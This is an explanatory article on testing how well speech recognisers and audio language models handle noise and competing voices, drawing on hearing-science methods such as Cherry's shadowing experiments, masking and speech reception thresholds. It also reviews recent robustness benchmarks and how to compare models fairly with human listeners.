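# Testing the robustness of speech models with methods from human hearing research

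## How people follow one voice among many, and how speech models take in sound

A speech model is a computer system that takes speech as its input. A speech recogniser turns the speech into text (automatic speech recognition, or ASR). An audio language model takes in the sound without a separate transcription step, and can answer a question about a recording, summarise it or carry out a spoken request. Both do well with one clear voice in a quiet room, but people often speak in kitchens, cars and open-plan offices where others are talking too. Human listeners can cope with this up to a point, and since the early 1950s hearing scientists have measured how they do it and where they fail. These experiments can also serve as tests for machines, but using them that way requires some understanding of what a listener does with a mixture of voices and what happens to a recording on its way into a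 model.

### Cherry's experiments

Colin Cherry, an engineer at Imperial College London, ran the founding experiments while visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) asked how people recognise what one person is saying while others speak at the same time. He named this the "cocktail party problem", and from the start he also asked on what logical basis one could design a filter to do the same job. He listed several things that might help a human listener: voices come from different directions, lips and gestures are visible, speakers differ in pitch, speed and accent, and some words are much more likely than others to follow the words before them.

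Cherry then removed every cue except the probability of one word following another. He recorded one speaker reading two passages, both on the same tape. Listeners had to repeat one of the passages phrase by phrase, replaying the tape as often as they liked. They found this very hard, and one shut his eyes to concentrate and played some phrases 10 to 20 times. Yet they separated the passages almost completely. They seldom moved a phrase from one passage to the other, and when they did, the phrase was often a likely continuation of the words before it. Cherry took this as a sign that they were relying on their knowledge of which words tend to follow which.

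To test the idea, he strung together 150 clichés, such as "beating about the bush", to make a pair of messages that listeners could not separate using such knowledge. Each word in a cliché helps listeners predict the next word, but a cliché gives them little clue to which one will follow. Listeners caught a word or two and produced the whole cliché, but they took clichés from both messages about equally, and separating the messages appeared impossible.

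The difficulty disappeared when Cherry used headphones to play one message to the left ear and another to the right, still in the same speaker's voice. He asked listeners to repeat one of them aloud as it arrived, a task that later researchers call shadowing, and they found it easy. They repeated the words correctly but slightly late, in a flat voice, and sometimes with little idea of what the passage was about.

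Listeners could afterwards say almost nothing about the message in the other ear. Cherry varied that message, using each listener only once so that nobody knew what to expect. Listeners always recognised ordinary speech as speech, always noticed a steady 400 Hz tone and nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's. They could not report any words, and they did not notice when the English changed to German. Some mistook reversed speech for normal speech.

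In another test, Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a long delay between them and slowly shortened the delay. Nearly all listeners eventually noticed that the ignored ear was getting the same words, mostly when the delay had shrunk to between six and two seconds. They were evidently taking in some words from that ear, at least when the words matched what they were repeating.

### How listeners sort a mixture into sources

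Cherry showed that people can separate voices. The psychologist Albert Bregman, of McGill University, supplied the standard account of how they decide which sounds belong together. Bregman (2008), in *Auditory Scene Analysis*, uses the title phrase for the process of sorting a mixture into separate sources. The wave that reaches the ear is the sum of the waves from every source, and listeners could split that sum in an enormous number of ways. They narrow the choice by relying on regularities in how natural sources behave. The result is a set of streams, each a sequence of sounds heard as coming from one source. If the process goes wrong, a syllable from one voice can join a syllable from another and make a word that nobody said.

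Part of following one voice is grouping the components of it that are present at the same moment. Sounds from one source tend to start and stop together, so listeners group frequencies that start at the same time. Their onsets can differ by a few tens of milliseconds and still be grouped, according to *Auditory scene analysis in music*, a review by Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues (2026). Harmonicity is another strong cue. A voiced sound consists of a fundamental frequency and its whole-number multiples, so a voice at 120 Hz also has energy at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on. Listeners hear components that fit one such series as a single sound with a single pitch. If one component is mistuned by about 2%, they begin to hear it as a separate tone.

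Listeners also have to connect sounds over time. They tend to group successive sounds into the same stream when the sounds are similar in pitch, location or timbre (the quality that distinguishes a voice from a trumpet on the same note). A fast alternation of high and low tones can therefore split into two streams, and synthetic speech stops sounding continuous if the pitch of the voice suddenly jumps.

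None of these cues is reliable alone. Yodellers change pitch abruptly, echoes blur onsets, and a single-channel recording removes differences in location. Bregman likens grouping to a vote, in which several weak cues together decide the result. Removing one cue in a test may have no visible effect if the others are enough to decide the grouping, so the absence of an effect does not show that the cue was unused.

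Bregman distinguishes automatic grouping, which he calls "primitive", from learned grouping. Automatic grouping uses regularities that hold everywhere, such as common onset, and he expects to find it in young infants and other animals. Learned grouping uses patterns a listener has picked up, such as the words of a language, musical scales, or the voice of one's own child. Cherry's listeners, who heard two passages on one tape, must have relied heavily on learned grouping. Learned grouping can also happen without effort, as when one's own name pops out of the background in a crowded room (Bregman, 2008).

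Researchers disagree about how cleanly innate and learned grouping can be separated. Bronkhorst (2015), in *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, a review of research on speech heard among other speech, finds the idea of learned grouping problematic because learned patterns in speech are hard to tell from innate ones. The role of attention is also unsettled. Some brain recordings suggest that streams form while a person is busy with a visual task, whereas behavioural experiments suggest that they hardly form when the person is attending to the other ear. Siedenburg and colleagues point to machine-learning systems that acquire grouping principles by training on related tasks, and conclude that the principles are rules of thumb drawn from regularities in the acoustic world. If they are right, a speech model could also acquire these principles from training data in which they were useful, but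 whether a particular model has done so would need to be tested.

### Masking, signal-to-noise ratio and attention

Hearing scientists call the sound a listener is trying to follow the target, and any sound that interferes with it a masker. Interference comes in two forms. In energetic masking, the masker covers the target at the same time and frequency. *Cognitive Spare Capacity and Speech Communication*, an overview of listening under difficult conditions, gives the example of an air-conditioning fan that drowns out the quieter parts of a sentence. Informational masking is the interference that remains when the target is audible. For example, when two colleagues with similar voices talk at once, both may be loud enough to hear, but the listener attributes a word to the wrong person or gets distracted.

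Most real maskers produce both energetic and informational masking. *Age-Related Differences in the Effects of Masker Cuing* explains that steady noise produces mainly energetic masking, while a competing talker produces both. So a system that fails when other people are talking may be failing because of either or both.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how strong the target is relative to the masker. It is the level of the target minus the level of the masker, in decibels, or equivalently

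SNR = 10 × log₁₀(target power ÷ masker power).

A voice at 65 dB beside a fan at 60 dB has an SNR of +5 dB, so it has about three times the fan's power. A voice at 60 dB against traffic at 66 dB has an SNR of −6 dB, or about a quarter of the traffic's power. At 0 dB, the voice and the noise have equal power. Bronkhorst gives roughly this figure as the theoretical SNR of a typical cocktail party, though the SNR at real parties is often lower. At 0 dB, people understand sentences easily and isolated words somewhat less well.

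Bronkhorst cites an experiment in which people who had learned a second language after the age of 14 needed a signal-to-noise ratio 4 to 5 dB higher than native listeners did to understand half the sentences. He equates that difference with tripling the number of interfering talkers.

Following one voice also requires selective attention, the selection of some incoming information for further processing by a system that cannot process all of it. People can direct their attention deliberately, as Cherry's listeners did when told to follow the right ear, but a sudden noise can also capture it. Psychologists based their early theories of attention on shadowing experiments and disagreed about how far the brain processes what a person ignores. Some held that it extracts only simple features such as pitch, others that it works out the meaning of everything, and Anne Treisman proposed that it processes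 ignored speech up to its meaning but with fewer resources. Bronkhorst criticizes this work, partly because a listener's attention, which can shift within 100 to 200 milliseconds, may have slipped to the other ear without the experimenter knowing.

### From waveform to language model

A machine starts with a recording's waveform, a list of numbers that give the air pressure at the microphone at successive instants. Speech is commonly sampled at 16 kHz, which produces 16,000 numbers per second.

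Many systems next compute a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, measures the energy in a set of frequency bands within each window and takes the logarithm of each measurement. The bands usually follow the mel scale, which spaces them more closely at low frequencies, roughly in line with human pitch perception. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a fairly typical model, which uses 25-millisecond windows, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds and measures 128 bands. This produces 100 columns of 128 numbers for each second of sound.

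An encoder then condenses the spectrogram into a shorter series of vectors, or embeddings. The encoder is a neural network, usually one already trained on a large amount of speech. HyperCLOVA's encoder produces 25 embeddings a second, so each covers 40 milliseconds. Some encoders skip the spectrogram and learn their own features from the waveform.

The last stage of a speech recogniser turns the encoder's output into text. OpenAI's Whisper generates the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the encoder's output and the text so far, so it has something like the store of word probabilities that Cherry ascribed to his listeners. Other recognisers assign each time step a probability for every character and for a "blank", then merge repeated characters and delete the blanks.

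An audio language model passes the encoder's output to a language model instead. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, set out the general scheme, which for a model that answers in text comes down to three steps:

1. H = Enc(X). The encoder turns the waveform X into a series of representations H.
2. S = Adp(H). An adapter, often a small network, shortens the series and converts it into vectors of the size that the language model accepts.
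3. t = Seq(S, P). The language model takes S together with the embedded text P, which holds the user's written instruction, and generates the next piece of text t. It adds t to the text and repeats the step.

Developers often freeze the encoder and the language model and train little besides the adapter, as *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) notes. The language model then processes sound using mechanisms it learned from text.

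The representations in H may be continuous vectors, as in HyperCLOVA's encoder, or discrete tokens, which are entries from a fixed, learned codebook that the language model can treat like words. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which correspond roughly to speech sounds and carry less information about the speaker, from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and preserve the speaker's voice much better. A language model that receives only phonetic tokens has little information for telling mixed voices apart when a user asks it to follow the woman and ignore the man.

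Models also differ in how many representations they use per second. The encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni produces 12.5, according to *OmniCodec* (2026). Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, an older page of developer documentation, gives 32 tokens per second for Gemini. One vector can describe changes within the stretch of time it covers, so a low rate does not necessarily mean lost detail, but later stages cannot recover any detail the encoder drops.

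### What each route can lose

Before audio language models, language models usually responded to speech through a pipeline, or cascade, in which a recogniser produces a transcript that a text-only language model takes as input. Arora and colleagues call this a strong baseline for many tasks. But the transcript holds only words, so it loses tone of voice, emotion, the speaker's identity and often sarcasm. Recognition errors also pass into the answer. If the recogniser runs two talkers' words together, the language model can use only their meaning to tell them apart, which puts it in roughly the same position as Cherry's listeners with the clichés.

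An audio language model has access to all the acoustic detail that its encoder preserves. Access is not use, however. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the acoustic surplus of a task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct answer, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells about another. Where the surplus is near zero, an audio language model and a cascade should give the same answers and make the same mistakes, provided that both contain the same language model. Billa built such matched pairs. On sorting news stories by topic, the audio language model Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade. On recognising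 emotion, where direct access to the sound ought to pay, the three open-weight audio models scored between 30% and 44%, and the strongest cascade scored 52%.

Noise widened the gap on some tasks. With a babble of voices at 0 dB SNR, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while the strongest cascade lost 2.6 percentage points. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller loss to Whisper, which is robust because it was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. These figures are for an older Gemini model, since the code examples in Google's current developer guide, *Audio understanding*, use Gemini 3.8 Flash. Audio language models can also do better than cascades in noise. In examples at 5 dB SNR from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), an audio language model often recovered what the speaker wanted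 although the recogniser had garbled the transcript. In one case it identified the request correctly but replaced "rap" music with "rock". The paper's few examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

Some losses come earlier and can affect both routes. The most drastic is the loss of the second channel. Google's older page states that Gemini combines multiple channels into one, and *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) compares several widely used audio tokenizers in single-channel versions. Mixing the channels turns Cherry's easy headphone task into his hard one, in which both messages are on one tape. It can also make a task easier. In another experiment, Cherry switched a single message back and forth between the ears six or seven times a second, with a tiny silence at each switch, and listeners repeated fewer than 20% of the words. When both ears received the message with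 the same silences, they repeated 95 to 100%. A system that adds the channels gets practically the same signal in both conditions.

Speech models tend to discard phase next, which is the point that each component of a sound has reached in its cycle. *EntangleCodec* (2026), for example, computes its input from power spectrograms, which record energy but not phase. This loss may matter little with one channel, but it would matter with two, because small differences in arrival time between the ears help people keep talkers apart. Bronkhorst describes an experiment in which listeners picked the word that belonged to the correct sentence more than 90% of the time once the difference in arrival time exceeded 90 microseconds, about one and a half samples at 16 kHz. Separate power spectrograms for each ear would keep differences in loudness but lose most of these differences in timing.

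The missing high frequencies are the least serious of these losses for speech. Sampled audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so the 16 and 24 kHz tokenizers lose everything above 8 and 12 kHz, whereas a young person hears up to about 20 kHz. Most of what makes speech intelligible lies below 8 kHz, but part of the hiss of an "s" lies above it.

### Why borrow from hearing science

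Researchers commonly test a speech model's robustness by adding noise to an existing benchmark and measuring how far accuracy falls, as Billa did. The drop in accuracy does not show whether the noise covered the words, the system confused one talker with another, or the language model guessed wrong from partly correct input. Each of these problems calls for a different repair.

Hearing scientists have long studied a system they cannot inspect directly, and they have done so mainly through the design of the sounds. Cherry used one speaker for both messages so that listeners could not use differences between voices to tell them apart. Siedenburg and colleagues compare such simplified experiments to the minimal examples that programmers write to reproduce a bug. To find out how much of the interference between talkers was energetic, Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Determining the energetic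 and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, removed every patch of sound in which the masker was stronger than the target and tested listeners on the glimpses that remained. Large differences between types of masker then disappeared, which implies that energetic masking had not caused them.

Decades of such work have also produced human results to compare with a model's, such as how much mistuning makes a tone stand out and how many decibels louder a voice must be to be understood when a second voice is added. But tones and stock sentences are much simpler than the sound people hear in everyday life, and Bregman insists that researchers check laboratory principles against natural sound.

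Not every method for studying human hearing transfers to speech models. Some experiments ask people whether they hear one stream or two, and Siedenburg and colleagues judge the answers trustworthy. But a language model's report of two voices is generated text, which may reflect what people usually write about recordings more than the sound itself. Tasks with a right answer, such as repeating what the woman in a recording said, avoid this problem.

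## Deciding what to measure and what to compare it with

Before measuring anything, a tester has to decide whether the right answer is the words in the recording, the words a listener hears or the words the speaker wants acted on. The choice hardly matters for one clear voice, because all three are nearly always the same, but they can differ in a mixture of voices.

### Three standards of correctness

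Suppose a woman in her kitchen tells a voice assistant to "set the alarm for six". Just as she finishes, a radio guest with a similar voice begins a sentence with "thirty people came". Most people who listen to the recording hear a request to set the alarm for six thirty.

If the standard is what is physically in the signal, the right answer is two transcripts, one for each woman, with "thirty" in the guest's. If it is what a typical listener hears, the right answer is a single request for six thirty. If it is what the user wants done, the right answer is an alarm at six, and the assistant doesn't need to transcribe the guest's words. An assistant that sets the alarm for six thirty has made the same mistake as most people, which its owner would consider a fault and a scientist building a model of human hearing would consider a success.

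The signal standard is the easiest to apply, since a tester who mixes two clean recordings knows what each one contains. But it can be unreasonable, because if the radio is quiet enough, the kitchen voice may cover the guest's words so completely that no listener or machine could recover them. The listener standard requires an experiment, and listeners may disagree. If 60% report "six thirty" and 40% report "six", the tester has to take the majority answer or score the model against the split.

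The user standard depends on the transcript's purpose, even when there is only one voice. A speech therapist would want filler words and half-finished phrases kept, but someone dictating an email would not. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Basics* that languages and conversational customs also differ on whether a transcript should keep them.

### What current benchmarks measure

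Most robustness benchmarks use the signal standard and count errors against a known transcript. Five recent ones add different things to the speech, so they can be used to distinguish different causes of failure. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for judging the benchmarks' designs than for judging today's best systems.

The broadest is Speech Robust Bench. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Robust Bench*, assembled 114 perturbations, including background noise, echo, filtering, changes of pitch and speed, and alterations computed to make a recogniser fail. They added recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. Their basic measure is the rise in word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken:

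WERD = WER(degraded speech) − WER(clean speech).

OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 ranked first among the English models, while Nvidia's Canary, which then led a public leaderboard for speech recognition, ranked only fifth. The breakdown by perturbation showed that Canary was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo, real room acoustics and changes in speed and pitch, which a single average would have hidden.

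However, the noise in Speech Robust Bench is mild. The SNRs are 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, so even in the hardest condition the voice has ten times the power of the noise. People understand sentences easily at 0 dB. The recordings of meetings and dinner parties are much harder for the models, but Shah and colleagues compare them with clean audiobooks, so the difference reflects the combined effects of casual speech, several talkers and room acoustics.

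The averages also contain an implicit comparison with people. Shah and colleagues divide each rise in errors by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, so errors on good recordings count for more. The estimates come from programs that predict how people would rate a recording's quality, not how many words they would understand. Speech on a telephone line, for example, can sound poor and be perfectly intelligible. The weighting can also change the numbers a great deal. On accented Spanish, it turned a rise of 205 percentage points in Canary's WER into a score of 700%.

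SSEU-Bench, from Yin and Choi's *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* (2025), covers harder noise levels. It mixes clean speech from 104 people with sounds from homes, restaurants, metro stations and other places, at five SNRs from 10 to −10 dB. It also includes speech alone and background alone. The table gives the word error rates (%) of three open-weight audio language models.

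| Model | Speech alone | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 10.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 20.0 | 37.7 |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 1.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 45.8 |

Step-Audio makes less than half as many errors as Qwen2-Audio on speech alone, but it makes more errors than Qwen2-Audio when there is even fairly quiet background noise. Plotting error rate against noise level also lets a tester find the level at which a model reaches a given error rate.

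Yin and Choi then asked the models for the transcript, the place and the background events in one answer. Averaged over the five SNRs, Kimi-Audio's WER rose from 10.2% to 17.8%, while Step-Audio's fell from 22.3% to 19.0%. The sounds were the same, so the changes must have come from the request. The benchmark can therefore separate the effects of noise level from those of the task. Because the background contains no competing speech, the benchmark cannot test whether a model confuses one talker with another.

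*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the number of background sounds. It layered one to four recordings from a pasture, a storm, a classroom or an outdoor scene over speech, and gave eleven audio language models six tasks. With outdoor sounds, the WER of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni rose from 1.7% on clean speech to 5.7% with one added sound, 48.4% with two and 557% with four. Under heavy noise, some models repeated one word over and over or discussed the recording instead of transcribing it, so a WER as high as 557% does not measure how many words a model misheard.

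Adding sounds also adds energy. If each sound has the same power as the speech and the sounds are uncorrelated, the SNR with K sounds is −10 × log₁₀ K, which is 0 dB for one sound and −6 dB for four. A model could therefore fail because the scene is more complex or simply because the noise is louder. The exact levels are also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues describe a factor that scales each noise to the power of the speech but report fixing that factor at 1, which would leave the noise as recorded. They also cut off any peaks that exceed the digital range, so louder mixtures may contain more distortion.

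This design doesn't fully support two of the paper's conclusions. With three background sounds, Qwen3-Omni had a word error rate of 260% outdoors and 4.8% in the classroom, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to outdoor sounds that resemble speech, such as children playing. But the outdoor scene also includes the continuous sound of a stream, while typing and coughing in the classroom leave gaps in which a model can pick up words. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that noise harms reasoning more than perception, since one outdoor sound cut Qwen3-Omni's score on spoken arithmetic from 91% to 63% but barely affected its recognition of a speaker's gender. However, mishearing a single digit makes the answer to a sum wrong, while almost any stretch of a voice gives a clue to gender. Asking the model to transcribe each sum as well as solve it would show whether it heard the numbers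 correctly.

Tay and colleagues built the WildASR benchmark to separate the effects of recording conditions, the kind of speaker and the kind of language. They tested seven systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The most revealing condition adds short bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. They chose it because earlier work had linked long stretches without speech to invented text. The average WER rose from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% on English read aloud. Masking cannot explain the rise on conversation, because the noise covers no words.

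WildASR isolates the effects of recording conditions most clearly, because it includes the same utterance with and without each change. Its recordings of children, older adults and people with accents come from different collections, so the words and microphones change along with the speaker. It has no overlapping talkers. Error rates alone also cannot show where in a system a mistake begins. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) uses the same recordings to look for where mistakes begin inside recognisers.

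CASU, the last of the five, treats background sound as evidence. In *From Sounds to Scenes*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone saying "It's time to go", which means one thing with a school bell and another with an emergency siren. A system that perfectly isolated the voice would lose that difference. They combined synthetic speech, brief events and continuous background into scenes of up to 30 seconds, and wrote questions with four possible answers, such as whether the sounds contradict a speaker or what would follow if one sound were different. The best models scored about 70 to 75%.

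Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues masked layers with noise and retested Qwen2.5-Omni to see what each layer contributed. The model answered 55.2% of the "what if" questions correctly with speech alone and 65.4% with all the layers. On questions about the speakers' roles, the other layers added less than two points. The model therefore relied mostly on the words. This method can identify which layer an answer depends on, but not whether the model failed to detect a sound or detected it and drew the wrong conclusion.

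The right answers in CASU come from scripts written by a language model, and other language models and then people checked the questions. The answers are not a record of what typical listeners conclude. In one question, the right answer is that a beep in a kitchen came from a kettle, because water is boiling, but the model being tested chose a smoke detector. We would need an experiment to find out how many people would make the same mistake.

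Synthetic speech is another reason for caution. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 21.7% on real children's speech, but 3.7% when Tay and colleagues had a program speak the same words in a childlike voice.

### Making a comparison with listeners fair

WildASR includes a small human test. Annotators made errors on an average of 4.7% of the material, and the models did far worse in many conditions. To interpret such a gap, a tester has to make sure it wasn't caused by differences in how the humans and the models were tested.

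Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats, so the dropping may reflect poor control of their hands. Sometimes a difference remains after a fairer test. A chimpanzee cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

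Speech models can make errors that don't reflect how well they process sound. Tay and colleagues recorded a case in which the speaker said "Yeah" and the model replied that it could not listen to audio files, which counts as a transcription error. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a transcript in ten different wordings. The wording made almost no difference for English speech, but for Chinese-speaking children the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the ten wordings. A tester who used only one wording for those children could have reported a very different result depending on which one they chose.

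Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, and adapting the task to each where necessary. In a listening test, the first step is to match the audio. If a model's software combines two channels into one and removes everything above 8 kHz, listeners should hear that version. Otherwise they get the benefit of two ears, which made Cherry's headphone task easy, and the result partly reflects differences in the audio. A developer who wants to know whether a product can replace a person in the room should instead let the person use both ears.

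Listeners and the model also need matching instructions and cues. If listeners know to follow the woman's voice, or have heard a sample of it, the model needs the same information in a form it can use. Listeners usually get practice trials because an unfamiliar task is hard at first. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a few worked examples in the prompt.

Choosing different listeners can change the result as much as choosing a different model. Late learners of a language need a higher SNR than native listeners, so reports of human scores should state the listeners' first language. Listeners should also take a hearing test, since people can lose sensitivity to high frequencies without noticing. Online experiments usually screen listeners less thoroughly. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) played Bach to online participants, admitted only those who identified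 it as music, and included trials with an obvious answer to catch anyone not paying attention. On average, 77% passed all the checks. Such checks catch broken headphones and careless participants, but someone with mild hearing loss would pass.

People's scores also depend on effort. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a set of abstract puzzles, warns that its average scores would probably have been different with different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that an algorithm, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without tiring. Testers can keep sessions short and mix the order of conditions so that fatigue does not affect only one condition.

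Differences in memory can also make a comparison between models and people unfair. A model can usually draw on its representation of the whole clip while it writes an answer, but a person who hears 30 seconds of conversation once has forgotten part of it by the time the question appears. Using short sentences or letting people replay the clip reduces this problem.

The way listeners are asked to answer can determine whether they seem to understand anything. Lepori and Firestone used speech that a program had mangled so that a recogniser still acted on it while people reportedly heard noise. In the earlier work that introduced these sounds, nobody could transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone instead gave people two choices, so guessing would score 50%. Their participants picked the real clip over the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time, and chose the right answer to a spoken sum 64.6%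 of the time. If people either understood a sum or guessed at random, a score of 64.6% means that they understood about 29% of the sums. If a model chooses among four answers while people have to write down every word, their scores are not comparable.

Finally, the test material may have been in the model's training data. Speech Robust Bench and RSA-Bench both use LibriSpeech, a collection of readings from public-domain books. A language model may have been trained on the text of those books even if it was never trained on the recordings, and could then fill in a masked word from memory. Researchers can test for this by recording new sentences and comparing the model's scores on the old and new ones at the same SNR.

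People also benefit from familiar phrases, as Cherry's clichés showed, so the aim is to give people and models material that is equally new to them. Testers also shouldn't assume that people would get everything right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which testers can avoid by measuring how well people do.

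### Measures of agreement

The similarity between listeners and models on the same test can be measured in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The table below shows invented scores (% of words correct) for listeners and two models in four conditions.

| Condition | Listeners | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| One talker of the opposite sex | 80 | 60 | 60 |
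| One talker of the same sex | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Two talkers of the same sex | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The simplest measure is the difference in average accuracy. On this measure Model B matches the listeners exactly, and Model A is 20 points worse.

The root-mean-square error does not let gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With hᵢ for the listeners' score in condition i, mᵢ for the model's and n for the number of conditions,

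RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²].

Both models miss by 20 points in every condition, so both have an RMSE of 20.

Correlation across conditions ignores the overall level and measures whether the conditions that are hard for listeners are also hard for the model. Model A has a correlation of 1 with the listeners, since it scores below them by the same amount in every condition. Model B has a correlation of −0.45. It does better than people when the competing voices resemble the target, which suggests that it separates voices in a different way. Model B does better on average accuracy, Model A does better on correlation, and the two tie on RMSE. With only four conditions, one odd result could change a correlation a good deal.

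None of these measures shows whether the model and the listeners fail on the same sentences. For that, a tester compares them item by item and corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a listener and a model each get 70 of 100 sentences right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. If they fail on the same 30 sentences, κ is 1. If they have no failures in common, they agree on only 40%, and κ is −0.43, although their accuracy is still 70%. Two people do not fail on exactly the same sentences either, so a model of human hearing could reasonably be expected to agree with a listener only as well as another listener does.

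### Does a machine need to hear as people do?

Human results can help in testing a speech recogniser even if it does not process sound as people do, though how they help depends on the purpose of the test. For many products, a developer can reasonably object that the recogniser only needs to get the words right, however it does so.

When a model is meant to predict what people will hear, its results should match theirs. A film studio, for example, might want software that estimates whether an audience will catch a line of dialogue over the music. If the software recognizes words that the audience would miss, it will rate a mix as clear when viewers cannot follow it. A scientific model of hearing should likewise reproduce people's illusions and mistakes as well as their successes.

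For most assistants and transcription systems, human results are better treated as a minimum. If ordinary listeners understand a recording, the information is in the signal, so noise does not excuse a system that fails on it. But systems need not stop there. Cherry's listeners could not report any words from the ear they ignored, but software that transcribes a meeting should record both conversations if it can. The minimum should also reflect how people would actually do the job, which may include using two ears and asking the speaker to repeat something.

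Human results can also serve purely as a diagnostic. Listeners usually understand a talker better when a competing talker is of the opposite sex. If a model does not, it is probably making little use of differences between voices. Its developer might then train it on more mixtures of voices or add a second microphone, though only the training would make it more like a person.

Matching human scores would not prove that a model works as people do, either. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. In a case study on visual reasoning, they found that feedback connections might not be necessary, contrary to earlier suggestions. A speech model could likewise match listeners' accuracy in every condition but process the sounds differently.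 To find out, a tester would need new sounds for which the two ways of processing give different answers.

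## Measuring how much noise a model can stand

Hearing clinics have a standard measure of how well someone copes with noise, called the speech reception threshold (SRT). They play sentences in noise and vary the SNR to find the value at which the person gets half the words right. Lower is better, and a listener with an SRT of −7 dB still gets half the words right when the noise has five times the power of the speech. A tester can measure a speech model's SRT in the same way, and most of the work is preparing the sounds and counting the words.

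### Choosing the sentences

People and recognisers both fill in what they miss with what they expect, so the tester first has to decide how predictable the sentences should be. In *Age of Acquisition Modulates Alpha Power During Bilingual Speech Comprehension in Noise*, noise lowered listeners' accuracy more when the rest of the sentence did little to predict the word. Predictable sentences therefore produce lower thresholds, and the threshold partly measures knowledge of the language.

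Clinics that want to limit guessing often use a matrix test. *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* (2021) describes the German version, which uses 50 common words and builds every sentence from a name, verb, number, adjective and object, as in "Peter got four large rings". Ten words for each position give 100,000 possible sentences, and *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* (2022) notes that listeners are unlikely to guess one from those they have already heard. Matrix tests exist in more than 20 languages, which helps testers compare a model across languages.

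The fixed pattern has another advantage when researchers build a small recogniser for the test itself. They can give it a perfect model of the grammar, so the score depends mainly on how well it handles the sound, according to *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments* (2021). A general recogniser such as Whisper has already learned which words tend to go together, and matrix sentences like the one about Nina's seven heavy tables are rare in the text it learned from. A tester can measure how many decibels context is worth to the model by comparing its thresholds for everyday sentences and matrix sentences, using the same voice and noise.

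### Mixing speech and noise

The simplest masker is steady noise with the same average spectrum as the sentences, though the choice of masker can change the threshold a great deal. To mix it with the speech at a chosen SNR, the tester multiplies every sample of the masker by a gain

g = (speech RMS ÷ masker RMS) × 10^(−SNR/20).

RMS, or root mean square, measures amplitude as the square root of the average of the squared samples. The exponent contains 20 instead of the 10 in the formula for power because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

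Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.05, the masker has an RMS of 0.10, and the tester wants a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB. The gain g applied to the masker is the ratio of the speech RMS to the masker RMS, 0.5, multiplied by 10^0.3, which is about 2.0, so g is about 1.0. The masker hardly needs to change because it already has twice the amplitude of the speech, a difference of about 6 dB.

If 30% of a clip is silence, its average power is 1.5 dB lower than that of the speech alone. Two laboratories can therefore report signal-to-noise ratios 1.5 dB apart for the same mixture if only one of them includes the pauses. *Moonshine* (2024), which describes a speech recogniser, removes the quiet sections before computing the power. Either method works if the tester states which one they used.

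The same developers noticed that Whisper's robustness also varies with the loudness of the speech, even without noise. Their own recogniser fell behind Whisper when they turned the speech down by more than 40 dB. A tester should therefore keep the speech at one level and change only the masker. If a loud masker pushes the mixture beyond the digital range, turning the speech and masker down by the same factor avoids distortion and leaves the SNR unchanged.

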